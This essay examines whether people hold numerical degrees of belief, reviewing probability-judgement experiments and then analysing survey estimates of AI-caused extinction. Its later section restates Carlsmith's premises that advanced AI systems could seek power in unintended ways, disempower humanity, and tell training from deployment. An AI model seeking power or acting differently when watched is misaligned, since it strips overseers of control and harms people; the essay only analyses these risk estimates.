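A simple imaginary machine shows how this could work. It has a glass tube for each of several propositions, with a label such as "the shop is open". Evidence for a proposition adds water to its tube, and evidence against it drains some. The higher the water in the shop's tube, the more the machine prepares to visit the shop. The machine contains no numerals, and no second label records the level, but the level affects what the machine does, and anyone with a ruler can measure it. In a person, the level might correspond to how strongly a representation is active or how readily it prompts a conclusion. So a degree of belief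 could influence reasoning without being the content of any representation. Harman can still say that the level isn't a premise, since nobody could state it, but that doesn't show that it plays no part in reasoning.

If minds do work in this way, though, Harman can still object to the number of tubes they would need. A machine ready to conditionalize on any combination of evidence about eleven propositions would need 2,047 tubes, just as a mind that stored numbers would need 2,047 numbers. Storing comparisons wouldn't save space either. The eleven propositions have 2,048 combinations of truth and falsity, which form 2,096,128 pairs. A single ranked list would avoid storing each pair, but it would have 2,048 entries and still wouldn't determine how two combinations together compare with a third.

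The shopper also needs conjunctions when she learns something. Suppose she sees that the lights are on. Under the rule that matches conditionalization, she should now be more confident that the shop is open than that it has milk if she was already more confident that it was open and the lights were on than that it had milk and the lights were on. To be prepared for every combination of evidence, she would need a comparison for each. She can avoid storing them if she works them out when needed or has a compact network of connections, but those are separate replies to Harman, and they work equally well for numbers.

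The measurement reply therefore refutes Harman's inference from the absence of stored numbers to the conclusion that explicit belief is all-or-nothing. Those who give this reply concede that people don't store numerical degrees of belief. The reply doesn't refute his claim that nobody could store an entry for every combination, whether the entries are numbers, levels or comparisons. It also doesn't refute his claim that people can be rational without numerical degrees, although Stefánsson would still require their comparisons to be coherent.

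Ordinary people may also have nothing stable to measure. A bag of flour has a mass before anyone weighs it, and every accurate scale gives the same result. If the shopper switches between 30 and 40 red balls whether her friend begins with the first urn, begins with the last, or uses a wheel with coloured sectors instead, we could reasonably think that she already had a degree of confidence in rain and that he measured it. If her switch moved to between 55 and 65 because he began at the other end of the row, his questions would have helped to create the confidence he was trying to measure.

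## Do experiments show that people represent probabilities?

If someone sets a slider at 70%, or judges rain to be as likely as drawing a red ball from a particular urn, it doesn't follow that a graded mental state produced her answer. Suppose a shopper says there is a 90% chance that the corner shop is open this Sunday. She may have retrieved a stored number, or translated into a number a level of confidence that isn't numerical, like the level of water in a tube. She may instead have worked out the figure from an all-or-nothing belief about how often the shop was open on past Sundays, or imagined several Sundays and counted those on which it was open.

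Averages can mislead even more. If 70 of 100 shoppers are certain that the shop is open and 30 are certain that it is closed, their average answer is 70%, though nobody is 70% confident. Something similar can happen within one person over time. In experiments on probability matching, people repeatedly choose between two responses, one of which is correct on 70% of trials. Always choosing that response would make them right 70% of the time. Many choose it on roughly 70% of trials, which makes them right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They could have learned the number 0.7 and be using it badly, but Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) point out in *The Bayesian Sampler* that the same pattern would appear if a person recalled a single case on each trial and chose accordingly.

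An experimenter can tell these mechanisms apart only in situations where they lead to different answers. Someone who reads off a stored probability should give much the same answer each time, while the answers of someone who imagines a few cases should vary. Someone who divides the possibilities into equal cases should change her answer when the experimenter describes the possibilities differently. Few experiments separate all of these mechanisms, and some of the best known were not designed to.

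### Judging validity and judging likelihood

The brain-imaging study that philosophers cite most often on this question is Parsons and Osherson's *New Evidence for Distinct Right and Left Brain Systems for Deductive Versus Probabilistic Reasoning* (2001), which compares two ways of judging the same argument. For example, the argument "If the shop is open, the lights are on. The lights are on. So the shop is open" is invalid, because somebody may have left the lights on overnight, but its premises may still make its conclusion likely. Parsons and Osherson gave people identical arguments with instructions to reason either deductively or probabilistically, and measured their brain activity by positron emission tomography, which uses a radioactive tracer. Deductive reasoning activated mostly areas on the right side of the brain, and probabilistic reasoning mostly areas on the left.

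The arguments were the same, so a difference in what people read can't explain the difference in activity. Staffel takes the result to support a real difference between reasoning with outright beliefs and reasoning with degrees of belief, and so to count against Harman's view that degrees of belief take no part in mental processes.

The scans show that the two tasks make different demands on the brain, but not how the brain represents the answers. By Staffel's own description, the probabilistic task was not numerical. People judged whether a conclusion was highly likely, which someone can do by forming the ordinary belief that it is highly likely. Parsons and Osherson note that the areas active in probabilistic reasoning help to recall and evaluate knowledge of the world. We would expect this activity if people were thinking of reasons why the lights might be on in a closed shop, whether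 or not they already had a degree of belief.

The brain areas involved in deductive and probabilistic reasoning are also uncertain. Goel and Dolan (2004), in *Differential Involvement of Left Prefrontal Cortex in Inductive and Deductive Reasoning*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to scan 16 people as they reasoned deductively and inductively. Both kinds of reasoning activated many of the same areas, including the left lateral prefrontal cortex, but deduction involved the left inferior frontal gyrus more than induction did. Parsons and Osherson had associated the left inferior frontal cortex with probabilistic reasoning. The two studies used different tasks and scanners, and induction is not quite the same as judging probability, so Goel and Dolan's result isn't a direct failure to replicate Parsons and Osherson's. But other scans of deduction have found activity mainly on the left,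 mainly on the right or on both sides, so an argument about the nature of belief shouldn't depend on which hemisphere is active.

### Shapes on a screen

Probabilistic models of the mind have been particularly successful for perception and movement and, according to Zhu and colleagues, for language processing and intuitive physics. Harman's objection, however, concerns beliefs that people reason with. The visual system of someone driving in fog might give a blurred outline less weight than a sharp one, roughly in line with probability theory, without the driver believing anything about blur. So even very good evidence that perception handles uncertainty this way would not show that the shopper has a degree of belief about the shop.

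An experiment with 45 Princeton students tested something closer to Harman's argument. His count of combinations assumed that a person gets the probability of P given E by dividing the probability of both by the probability of E. *On the Provenance of Judgments of Conditional Probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) reports a test of whether people do this. The students looked at sets of 20 coloured triangles, squares and circles. Each set appeared four times, for one second each time, with the shapes rearranged so that nobody could count them. The students did not know that the sets repeated. On separate trials, they judged the probability that a randomly chosen shape was, for example, red, that it was a red square, and that it was a square assuming that it was red.

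Zhao and colleagues could then compare each student's direct answer to the third question with the quotient of her other two answers. They used sets with three levels of conditional probability.

| True conditional probability | Average direct judgement | Average result of dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.03 |

The direct judgements were much closer to the truth at the two lower levels. They were also closer at the highest level, but that difference could have been due to chance. The last average in the table is not a possible probability. Division gave inaccurate answers because the students tended to overestimate the number of red squares and, at the upper two levels, to underestimate the number of red shapes.

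Division can also exaggerate small errors. If the true figures are 0.1 for red squares and 0.3 for red, a student who says 0.2 for red gets 0.5, and one who says 0.4 gets 0.25. The two mistakes are equally large, but the results average 0.375, higher than the correct 0.33. Zhao and colleagues therefore also counted how often each student's divided figure was higher than her direct one, whatever the size of the gap. It was higher on about 80% of trials.

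The students apparently didn't reach their conditional probabilities by the division in Harman's argument. Zhao and colleagues found a better match with a different calculation, which divides the probability of a red square by the sum of the probabilities of a red square and a red shape that isn't square. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when applied to people's judgements, because judgements of the parts often add up to more than the judgement of the whole. Suppose a student says 0.2 for red squares, 0.3 for other red shapes and 0.3 for red shapes altogether. The first calculation gives 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and the second gives 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If people use the second, they do work with combinations, but with only two of them and only once somebody has asked, whereas Harman's shopper needed 1,024 in advance.

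But the students had just seen the answer on a screen. A person can have an impression of how many of the red shapes were squares, or of how full a car park is, without being more or less confident of any proposition. Zhao and colleagues' third experiment used future events, where there is nothing to count, so it is closer to the case of the spectator who forms a probability when she hears that a driver is short of fuel. Still, asking people for a number can show only that they can produce one.

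People may sometimes produce a probability by counting possibilities. In *Partition-Edit-Count* (2004), Fox and Levav argue that people typically divide a situation into cases they treat as interchangeable, discard those the evidence rules out, and report the fraction of the rest that are favourable. Franz could reach his 2/3 confidence of promotion by listing three possible bosses and counting the two who would promote him. In Fox and Levav's experiments, people gave graded answers, but small changes in wording and in how the experimenters grouped the events changed those answers. That is hard to explain if people were reporting a stored probability, which should not depend on the wording of the question.

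### Do people have two kinds of belief?

In *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief* (forthcoming in *Cognitive Science*), Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo asked whether people recognise graded and all-or-nothing beliefs in themselves. They had 279 American students say whether they agreed with each of 20 claims about politics, religion, morality and science, such as that marijuana should be illegal. The students then described each resulting belief by choosing either that they believed it was true or that they believed it was true with some probability between 50% and 100%. On average, they chose the second description for 8.72 of their 20 beliefs.

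Students were more likely to describe a belief as probabilistic if it was about science, and less likely if it was about what people should do. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) had found a related pattern in how people describe others' beliefs. Readers were more likely to call a story character's belief in someone's innocence probabilistic if the character held it because of the evidence than if the character held it out of loyalty. Nelson and colleagues expected evidence to matter in the same way for people's own beliefs, but their results were mixed. In the student sample, beliefs that people thought had stronger evidence were more often all-or-nothing.

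After making these choices, the students rated every claim from 0% to 100%, including the ones they had described in all-or-nothing terms. So someone who sees her belief as simply true can still give a number for it when asked. Nelson and colleagues give the example of Blake and Ping, who could both rate the claim that nuclear power is safe at 80%, even though only Ping thinks of it as a matter of probability. The researchers had reworded each claim so that the student agreed with it, yet about 9% of the ratings were below 50%. Some students were no doubt careless. Others may use "agree" for a weak kind of belief, like a football fan's belief about who will win the league. Or the slider may not measure the attitude that led them to agree.

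Two further samples, of 269 and 270 American adults, rated five political or five moral beliefs each. People were more likely to describe a belief as probabilistic if they admitted it might be mistaken, even after the researchers controlled for how extreme their rating was. This suggests that the descriptions reflect something about the belief and not just a habit of speech. But the instructions explained the distinction and gave examples of each kind, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the choices may partly reflect how comfortable people are with numbers. Harman could also accept the results and treat a probabilistic belief as an ordinary belief about probability.

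People also seem to track others' confidence differently from their beliefs. According to Bricker (2022), in *I Hear You Feel Confident*, we often infer what someone believes from what she can see. If Lucy can see only two of the three bananas on a table, we expect her to believe that there are two. We judge her confidence partly from her voice, since confident statements tend to end with a falling pitch and unconfident ones with a rising pitch. Bricker cites experiments by Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell in which listeners judged confidence quickly and accurately from such cues. People with damage to the right side of the brain can have trouble hearing both confidence and emotion in a voice. Bricker argues that we treat confidence as something like an emotion, and belief as a representation with no feeling attached.

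He warns against drawing firm conclusions about the mind from how we read other people's minds. A more specific concern is that a listener who hears doubt in Lucy's voice may be detecting a feeling of uncertainty rather than a degree of belief, and people's feelings of confidence don't always match how they would bet. Bricker replies that if listeners tracked the two separately, they should have less work to do when a voice is flat, but brain recordings suggest that they work harder. They may work harder only because they have to infer from the context what a speaker would otherwise have made obvious.

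*Belief in Psyontology* (Weisberg 2020) surveys work in cognitive psychology and draws the broadest conclusion from this kind of evidence, that beliefs can be categorical (all-or-nothing) or graded and that neither kind is more fundamental. On this view, saying that the shopper believes the shop is open describes an all-or-nothing belief, rather than roughly describing a degree of confidence. This supports Harman against philosophers who reduce belief to high confidence, but it contradicts him if he meant that all-or-nothing beliefs and their connections are enough to explain everything else. Graded beliefs may not be numerical, however, so someone could accept Weisberg's conclusion and still agree with Harman that people don't store probabilities.

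### Counting imagined cases

Some psychologists who use probability theory to model the mind now agree that the mind doesn't contain probabilities. In *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, Sanborn and Chater (2016) try to explain why Bayesian models work well for perception, language and movement even though people struggle with even simple questions about probability. They suggest that the brain draws samples rather than representing or calculating probabilities, meaning that it brings to mind particular cases, remembered or imagined, with likelier cases coming up more often.

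Zhu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coconut shy, a fairground game in which people throw balls to knock a coconut off a stick. Someone who wonders how likely she is to succeed can recall earlier throws or imagine new ones. In each throw, the coconut either falls or doesn't. If she imagines five throws and the coconut falls in two, she could estimate her chances as 2/5.

This simple method gives extreme answers when the sample is small. If she pictures only one throw and it succeeds, she should conclude that she can't miss. Jacob Bernoulli, one of the founders of probability theory, calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be practically certain of coming within 0.02 of the right figure. Modern methods bring that below 7,000, which is still far more than anyone could imagine before answering a question.

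Zhu and colleagues therefore propose that people adjust for the size of the sample, as if they had begun with a few extra cases on each side. If N is the number of cases and β is the number of extra cases on each side, then

estimate = (count + β) / (N + 2β).

With β = 1, someone who has pictured a single successful throw puts her chances at 2/3 rather than 1. Someone who draws five samples estimates (count + 1)/7, so the lowest answer she can give is 1/7, or about 14%, when the event appears in none of them.

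| Chance of the event | How often it is absent from all five samples | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 15% |
| 10% | 59% | 21% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 90% | almost never | 79% |

The second column is the chance of missing the event five times in a row, which for a 10% event is 0.9⁵. For the third column, a 1% event turns up an average of 0.05 times in five samples, which gives (0.05 + 1)/7 = 0.15. The averages are all closer to 50% than the true probabilities are. Psychologists call this conservatism, and have often found it when they ask people for probabilities.

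The adjustment makes estimates more accurate for events of middling probability but less accurate for rare ones, where an unadjusted count would usually give the nearly correct answer of zero. The size of the error depends on β. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from language, by counting how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" occur in a large collection of British texts and combining this with the numbers that people attach to them. Their estimate was 0.27, which means that five samples would put a 1% event at just under 6% on average, rather than 15%. So the theory predicts that people will overestimate small probabilities, but predicting by how much requires knowing the sample size and β.

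Sampling also explains why people's probability judgments are inconsistent. Suppose the corner shop is shut in one in five of the evenings the shopper imagines, and shut because the owner is ill in one in ten. Someone asks her how likely the shop is to be shut, and later how likely it is to be shut because the owner is ill. If she imagines five new evenings for each question, then about 17% of the time she will imagine more closures from illness for the second question than closures of any kind for the first. She will then rate closure from illness as more probable than closure for any reason, though it can't be. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the way she imagines evenings.

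People's estimates of frequency also depend on how easily examples come to mind. People wrongly think that more English words begin with *k* than have *k* as their third letter, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another experiment, people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel would end in *-ing* and how many would have *n* as their second-last letter. They gave the higher number for *-ing*, although every word ending in *-ing* also has *n* in that position. A coherent stored table of frequencies would not produce this mistake, but searching memory for examples easily could.

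These errors don't prove that people draw samples, because other theories predict many of the same ones. In a rival model, "probability theory plus noise", people count cases in memory but sometimes misread one. If someone had a very large memory and misread one case in seven, she would judge a 1% event to be 15% likely on average, just as if she had drawn five samples with β = 1. Zhu and colleagues show that the two theories predict the same average judgements of single events, of "A and B" and of "A or B", but different ones of conditional probabilities. In their two experiments, the sampling theory fit average judgements better. Which theory better fits the spread of a person's answers depends on how many samples one assumes she draws.

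*Naive Probability* (2015) describes another mechanism, in which an intuitive system forms rough magnitudes of belief without numbers, and a slower, deliberate system turns them into numbers. The intuitive system combines two magnitudes by averaging them. If the shopper is 0.8 confident that the shop is open and 0.4 confident that it has milk, averaging would make her 0.6 confident of both, which is more confident than she is of the milk alone. This theory also explains why people rate combinations too highly, but in this theory people have graded beliefs before anyone asks them for a number.

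### What a sampler has to store

If people do draw samples, they don't need to store Harman's table of combinations, which would have 2,048 entries for eleven propositions. Each imagined evening includes the owner's health, the state of the lights and whether the shop is open, so a single case covers every proposition. The shopper can answer a question about any combination, even one she has never thought about, by imagining some evenings and counting the ones that match.

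She does need a way of producing cases at roughly the right rates. If she relies on memory, she needs memories of past evenings, and if she relies on imagination, some process in her mind has to make the owner ill in about one imagined evening out of ten. A Bayesian network could do this with one random choice for each proposition. She would first settle whether the owner is ill, then whether the shop is open given his health, and then whether the lights are on given whether the shop is open. The five entries in that network are probabilities when written down, but in a brain they might only be tendencies for one thought to lead to another. Zhu and colleagues accept that people have a probabilistic model of their surroundings, perhaps an implicit one, but deny that people represent the probabilities.

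Sampling doesn't remove the difficulty of computation. Suppose the shopper learns something she would have expected on only one evening in a thousand. If she imagines evenings and keeps only those in which it happens, she will need to imagine about 5,000 to get five useful ones. A better method would start from the evidence and imagine how it might have come about, but she would have to know how to do that without distorting the rates. The hardness results for approximation also apply to drawing samples, so someone who relies on sampling will sometimes be badly wrong.

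Harman could welcome much of this, because the shop is either open or closed in each case she imagines, and she produces a number only if someone asks for one. But her confidence still comes in degrees, since the rate at which open shops come to mind affects what she concludes and does. That rate could stay the same while her answers vary. If an event has a chance of one half, someone who draws five samples will answer 29% or less about one time in five, and 71% or more just as often. If the theory is right, a single answer is a poor measure of her confidence, and an experimenter could get a better one by asking her again after she has forgotten her first answer. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to people's choices, their confidence in their own judgements and their response times, which gives experimenters more ways to test it.

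### "Fifty per cent" and the last digit

Some stated numbers don't express a probability. Zhao and colleagues cite Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) for the possibility that people who answer 0.5 mean that they don't know. It can be hard to tell them from people who have thought about the question and find both sides equally likely. One way to tell is to ask about more than two alternatives. If someone who knows nothing about the three horses in a race gives each a 50% chance of winning, the total is 150%, so she can't mean 50% as a probability.

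People who answer 50% because they have no idea can distort an average. Suppose 100 people estimate the chance of a power cut tomorrow. If 80 say 5% and the other 20 say 50% for this reason, the average is 14%, almost three times the estimate of those with an opinion. The median, or middle answer, is still 5%.

Average probability judgements can fail to add up to 1 even when a question has only two possible answers. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of Italian students gave the probability that the Duomo in Milan is taller than Notre-Dame in Paris, and another group gave the probability that Notre-Dame is taller. The students knew that the heights differed, so the two averages should have added up to about 1, but they added up to 0.72. Many students answered 0.5, so the others must have given quite low figures on average, perhaps because they could think of little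 in favour of whichever building the question mentioned first.

Some people, at the other extreme, distinguish 62% from 60%. Rounding their forecasts can show whether such differences contain information. Suppose we score each forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. If a forecaster says 62% for events that happen 62% of the time, rounding her forecasts to 50% adds 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.0144 to her average error. But if the events happen 60% of the time and she wavers between 58% and 62% for no good reason, rounding to 60% makes her slightly more accurate. So if rounding makes a group of forecasters less accurate, the digits it removed must have contained information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) tested forecasts of international events in this way and found that rounding made them less accurate.

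Such fine distinctions would be hard to produce from a few imagined cases. With five samples and β = 1, a person can give only six different answers, from 14% to 86% in steps of about 14 points. Forecasters who do better may draw many more samples or return to a question several times. They may also start from a statistic, such as how often governments of a certain kind have fallen within a year, and adjust it for the case at hand. If so, their precision comes from explicit beliefs about frequencies and some arithmetic, and Harman allowed that people can use probabilities in special cases of this kind.

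## What do reported probabilities of AI catastrophe tell us?

There has never been an AI catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the chance of one from past frequencies. AI researchers still give percentages when asked. In the latest survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human power. If people don't store numerical degrees of belief, we need another explanation of how researchers arrive at these percentages.

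### Three ways to arrive at 10%

A researcher who answers "10%" may have retrieved a number she already had, either a stored degree of belief or an ordinary belief that the probability is 10%. She may instead have used the percentage scale to measure a level of confidence that had no number. Or she may have had no settled level of confidence before she read the question, and constructed an answer from whatever came to mind.

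The three explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an interviewer changes the question but not the event.

| Where the 10% came from | New wording | Odds instead of percentages | Examples of rare events beside the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored number | Same answer | "1 in 10" | Same answer |
| A level of confidence she already had | Nearly the same answer | Roughly 1 in 10, with some error in using the scale | A small change, if the examples help her use the scale |
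| A judgement she made on the spot | Depends on what the words bring to mind | May be very different | May be very different |

A person's reported probability can vary somewhat and still measure her confidence, since her comparisons may determine only a range of probabilities. A better test is whether different methods of measurement preserve those comparisons. If she was already more confident of an AI catastrophe than of being killed by lightning, any good method should give the catastrophe a higher probability. If one method does and another gives it a lower probability, at least one has failed to measure what she thought beforehand.

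Survey researchers rarely ask the same person twice, so they mostly compare groups. This is good enough if they assign people to the groups at random, because the groups should then be equally worried on average.

### Naming a cause

AI Impacts made such a comparison in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. Nearly all answered one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the time limit.

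| Cause in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Extinction through loss of control of advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so nobody can coherently think it more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher answers. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. The obvious explanation is that the words "inability to control" suggest a particular way for things to go wrong, which makes extinction easier to imagine. Respondents with a stored number for extinction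 would not have produced this pattern, because they would have used that number as a minimum for the broader question.

The effect is small, though, and the medians exaggerate it. People favour round numbers, so few answers lie between 5% and 10%, and a small shift in the answers can move the median from one to the other. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent.

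A larger difference appeared when the same people answered in another format. Respondents supposed that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. They gave the worst kind an average of 9%, while answers to the three direct questions averaged 16.6% overall. Since extinction is only one extremely bad outcome, the 9% should have been the higher figure. The answers could be consistent if respondents thought that permanent disempowerment would not be so bad, or that AI is more dangerous before it can do everything. But we would also expect this pattern if people start by dividing their confidence equally among the listed possibilities and then adjust. They would start at 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for a question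 with five outcomes.

The researchers' predictions about when such machines will arrive changed even more. The combined answers of those who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited replied. The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Because 51% is just enough to put the median at 10%, the doubling may reflect a modest shift in opinion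 or a change in who replied.

### Percentages, odds and boxes

The response scale can have a much greater effect. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median was 2%.

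In a follow-up, people from the same sample of graduates filled in the blank in "1 in X". They also saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for tails on a coin toss, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Their median answer for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

These graduates clearly didn't retrieve a stored number and convert it. It is also hard to see how both answers could measure the same prior confidence. A 2% chance is 6,000 times the chance of dying from lightning, and 1 in 30 million is a hundredth of the chance of dying from lightning. Someone who already thought extinction from AI was more likely than a fatal lightning strike should have noticed that her answer had to be higher than the lightning figure she was shown.

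Perhaps the graduates had a vague prior opinion that extinction from AI is very unlikely, and the scale determined which number they gave. A person who thinks in whole percentages has no number to choose between 0% and 1%, and someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may feel that a very unlikely event needs several zeros. Their answers about extinction from any cause support this, with a median of 5% in the first format and 1 in 15 million in the second. Extinction from AI made up 40% of the total in the first format and 50% in the second, though the totals differed by a factor of 750,000. The graduates may have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers but no view of how large any of them is. Alternatively, they may have simply halved their answer for extinction from any cause.

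The follow-up both changed the scale and added the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. It also tested only the public. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and training in mathematics might protect AI researchers from such an effect, and point out that those who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher figures. That makes it less likely that a few examples would lower researchers' answers to one in millions, but nobody seems to have tested this on them.

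Merely asking people about a small probability may change it. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. However, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly 0 even when asked. Few of them can have thought it logically impossible. They more likely meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

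In a survey at Harvard in March 2026, people attending a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, chose from boxes that each covered a range of percentages. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% box. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on the question from which this one was adapted. The paper lists the boxes among the possible reasons for the gap, along with two years of AI progress and an added remark that AI development would continue unimpeded. Most of the gap is probably due to the audience, since people who go to hear about such a book are likely to be worried already.

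### The popularity of 10%

Some people do seem to retrieve a figure. Anyone who has stated a probability of catastrophe in public will remember it and may expect others to quote it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. But the paper's survey found that many AI experts had had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. An expert who has rarely thought about how AI could cause a catastrophe probably had no number in mind before the survey.

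In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports his answer. Someone can find 10% reasonable without being 10% confident, because they may find 5% and 20% reasonable too. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10% and called that absurdly high. His answer compares the chance with 10%, so it sets a lower limit without giving an exact probability.

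Experts also give 10% for very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert assumed rapid AI progress up to 2030 and gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten of 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century.

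A million deaths is a far lower threshold than 800 million or all of humanity, so one person could hardly give all of these events the same probability, whatever the deadlines. Different people answered each question, and they may disagree. But people may also use 10% as a convenient way to convey that a disaster is unlikely yet still worth worrying about, whatever the disaster is.

Some researchers decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers about the risk that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Three mathematics professors said 60–80% and others said the risk was low. A third group said too little is known for any estimate, so an average of the percentages leaves them out.

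### A number from six premises

A person can also reach a probability by explicit calculation. In a report he made public in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns what will happen by 2070. In short, the steps are:

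1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and strategy, and that can plan and understand their situation (0.65).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (0.80).
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (0.40).
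4. Some of the systems that people use do seek power in this way and cause enormous damage (0.65).
5. Some of this grows until humanity has permanently lost power (0.40).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects (0.95).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5%. A full table for six yes-or-no propositions would need 63 numbers, but Carlsmith needed only six because he followed a single path through it. If he learned that the first two steps had happened, he could multiply the other four numbers and get about 10%. But the six numbers can't tell him what to think if safe systems turn out to be easy to build and one causes enormous damage anyway. For that he would need entries from the other branches.

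This is one of the special cases in which Harman allowed that people can reason with probabilities. Carlsmith could then remember the result as an ordinary belief that the probability is about 5%, and recall it if someone asked for his estimate a month later.

The same question arises for the six numbers, which were not themselves calculated. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient, and that low and high choices for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. Raising each of the first five numbers by 0.1 makes the product 12%, and lowering each by the same amount makes it 1.8%. When Carlsmith recast the argument as three negatively worded premises, he got about 5% again, but he doubted that this did much to rule out framing effects, because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original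 six.

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. His method lets other people see which step they disagree about, which they can't do when a survey respondent gives only a figure such as 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as separate claims so that readers can look at the evidence for each. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

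### If nobody had a number beforehand

Even if most people who answer surveys about AI catastrophe make up their probabilities on the spot, their answers can still reflect what they think. A person who works out 104 + 3 on the spot still shows that she can add. Similarly, a researcher who constructs a probability when asked draws on what she knows about AI, and a high figure normally means that she finds the dangers easy to imagine and hard to dismiss.

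Expert answers also vary in sensible ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, the median for a comparable catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which is higher, as it should be, because it includes AI catastrophes. These experts may have had no number for either scenario until the institute described it, but their answers show that they think faster progress is more dangerous. Unlike them, someone adding 104 and 3 would give the same answer to any version of the question.

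A probability can be precise even if someone calculates it on the spot. Few people have memorized the probability of rolling two sixes, but anyone who works it out correctly gets exactly 1/36, because the method is reliable and the inputs are exact. The precision of Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate for the chance of an AI catastrophe is doubtful because its inputs are rough guesses, and it would be just as doubtful if he had remembered the figure for years. Rounding does make some geopolitical forecasts less accurate, but those forecasters could learn from the outcomes of past events.

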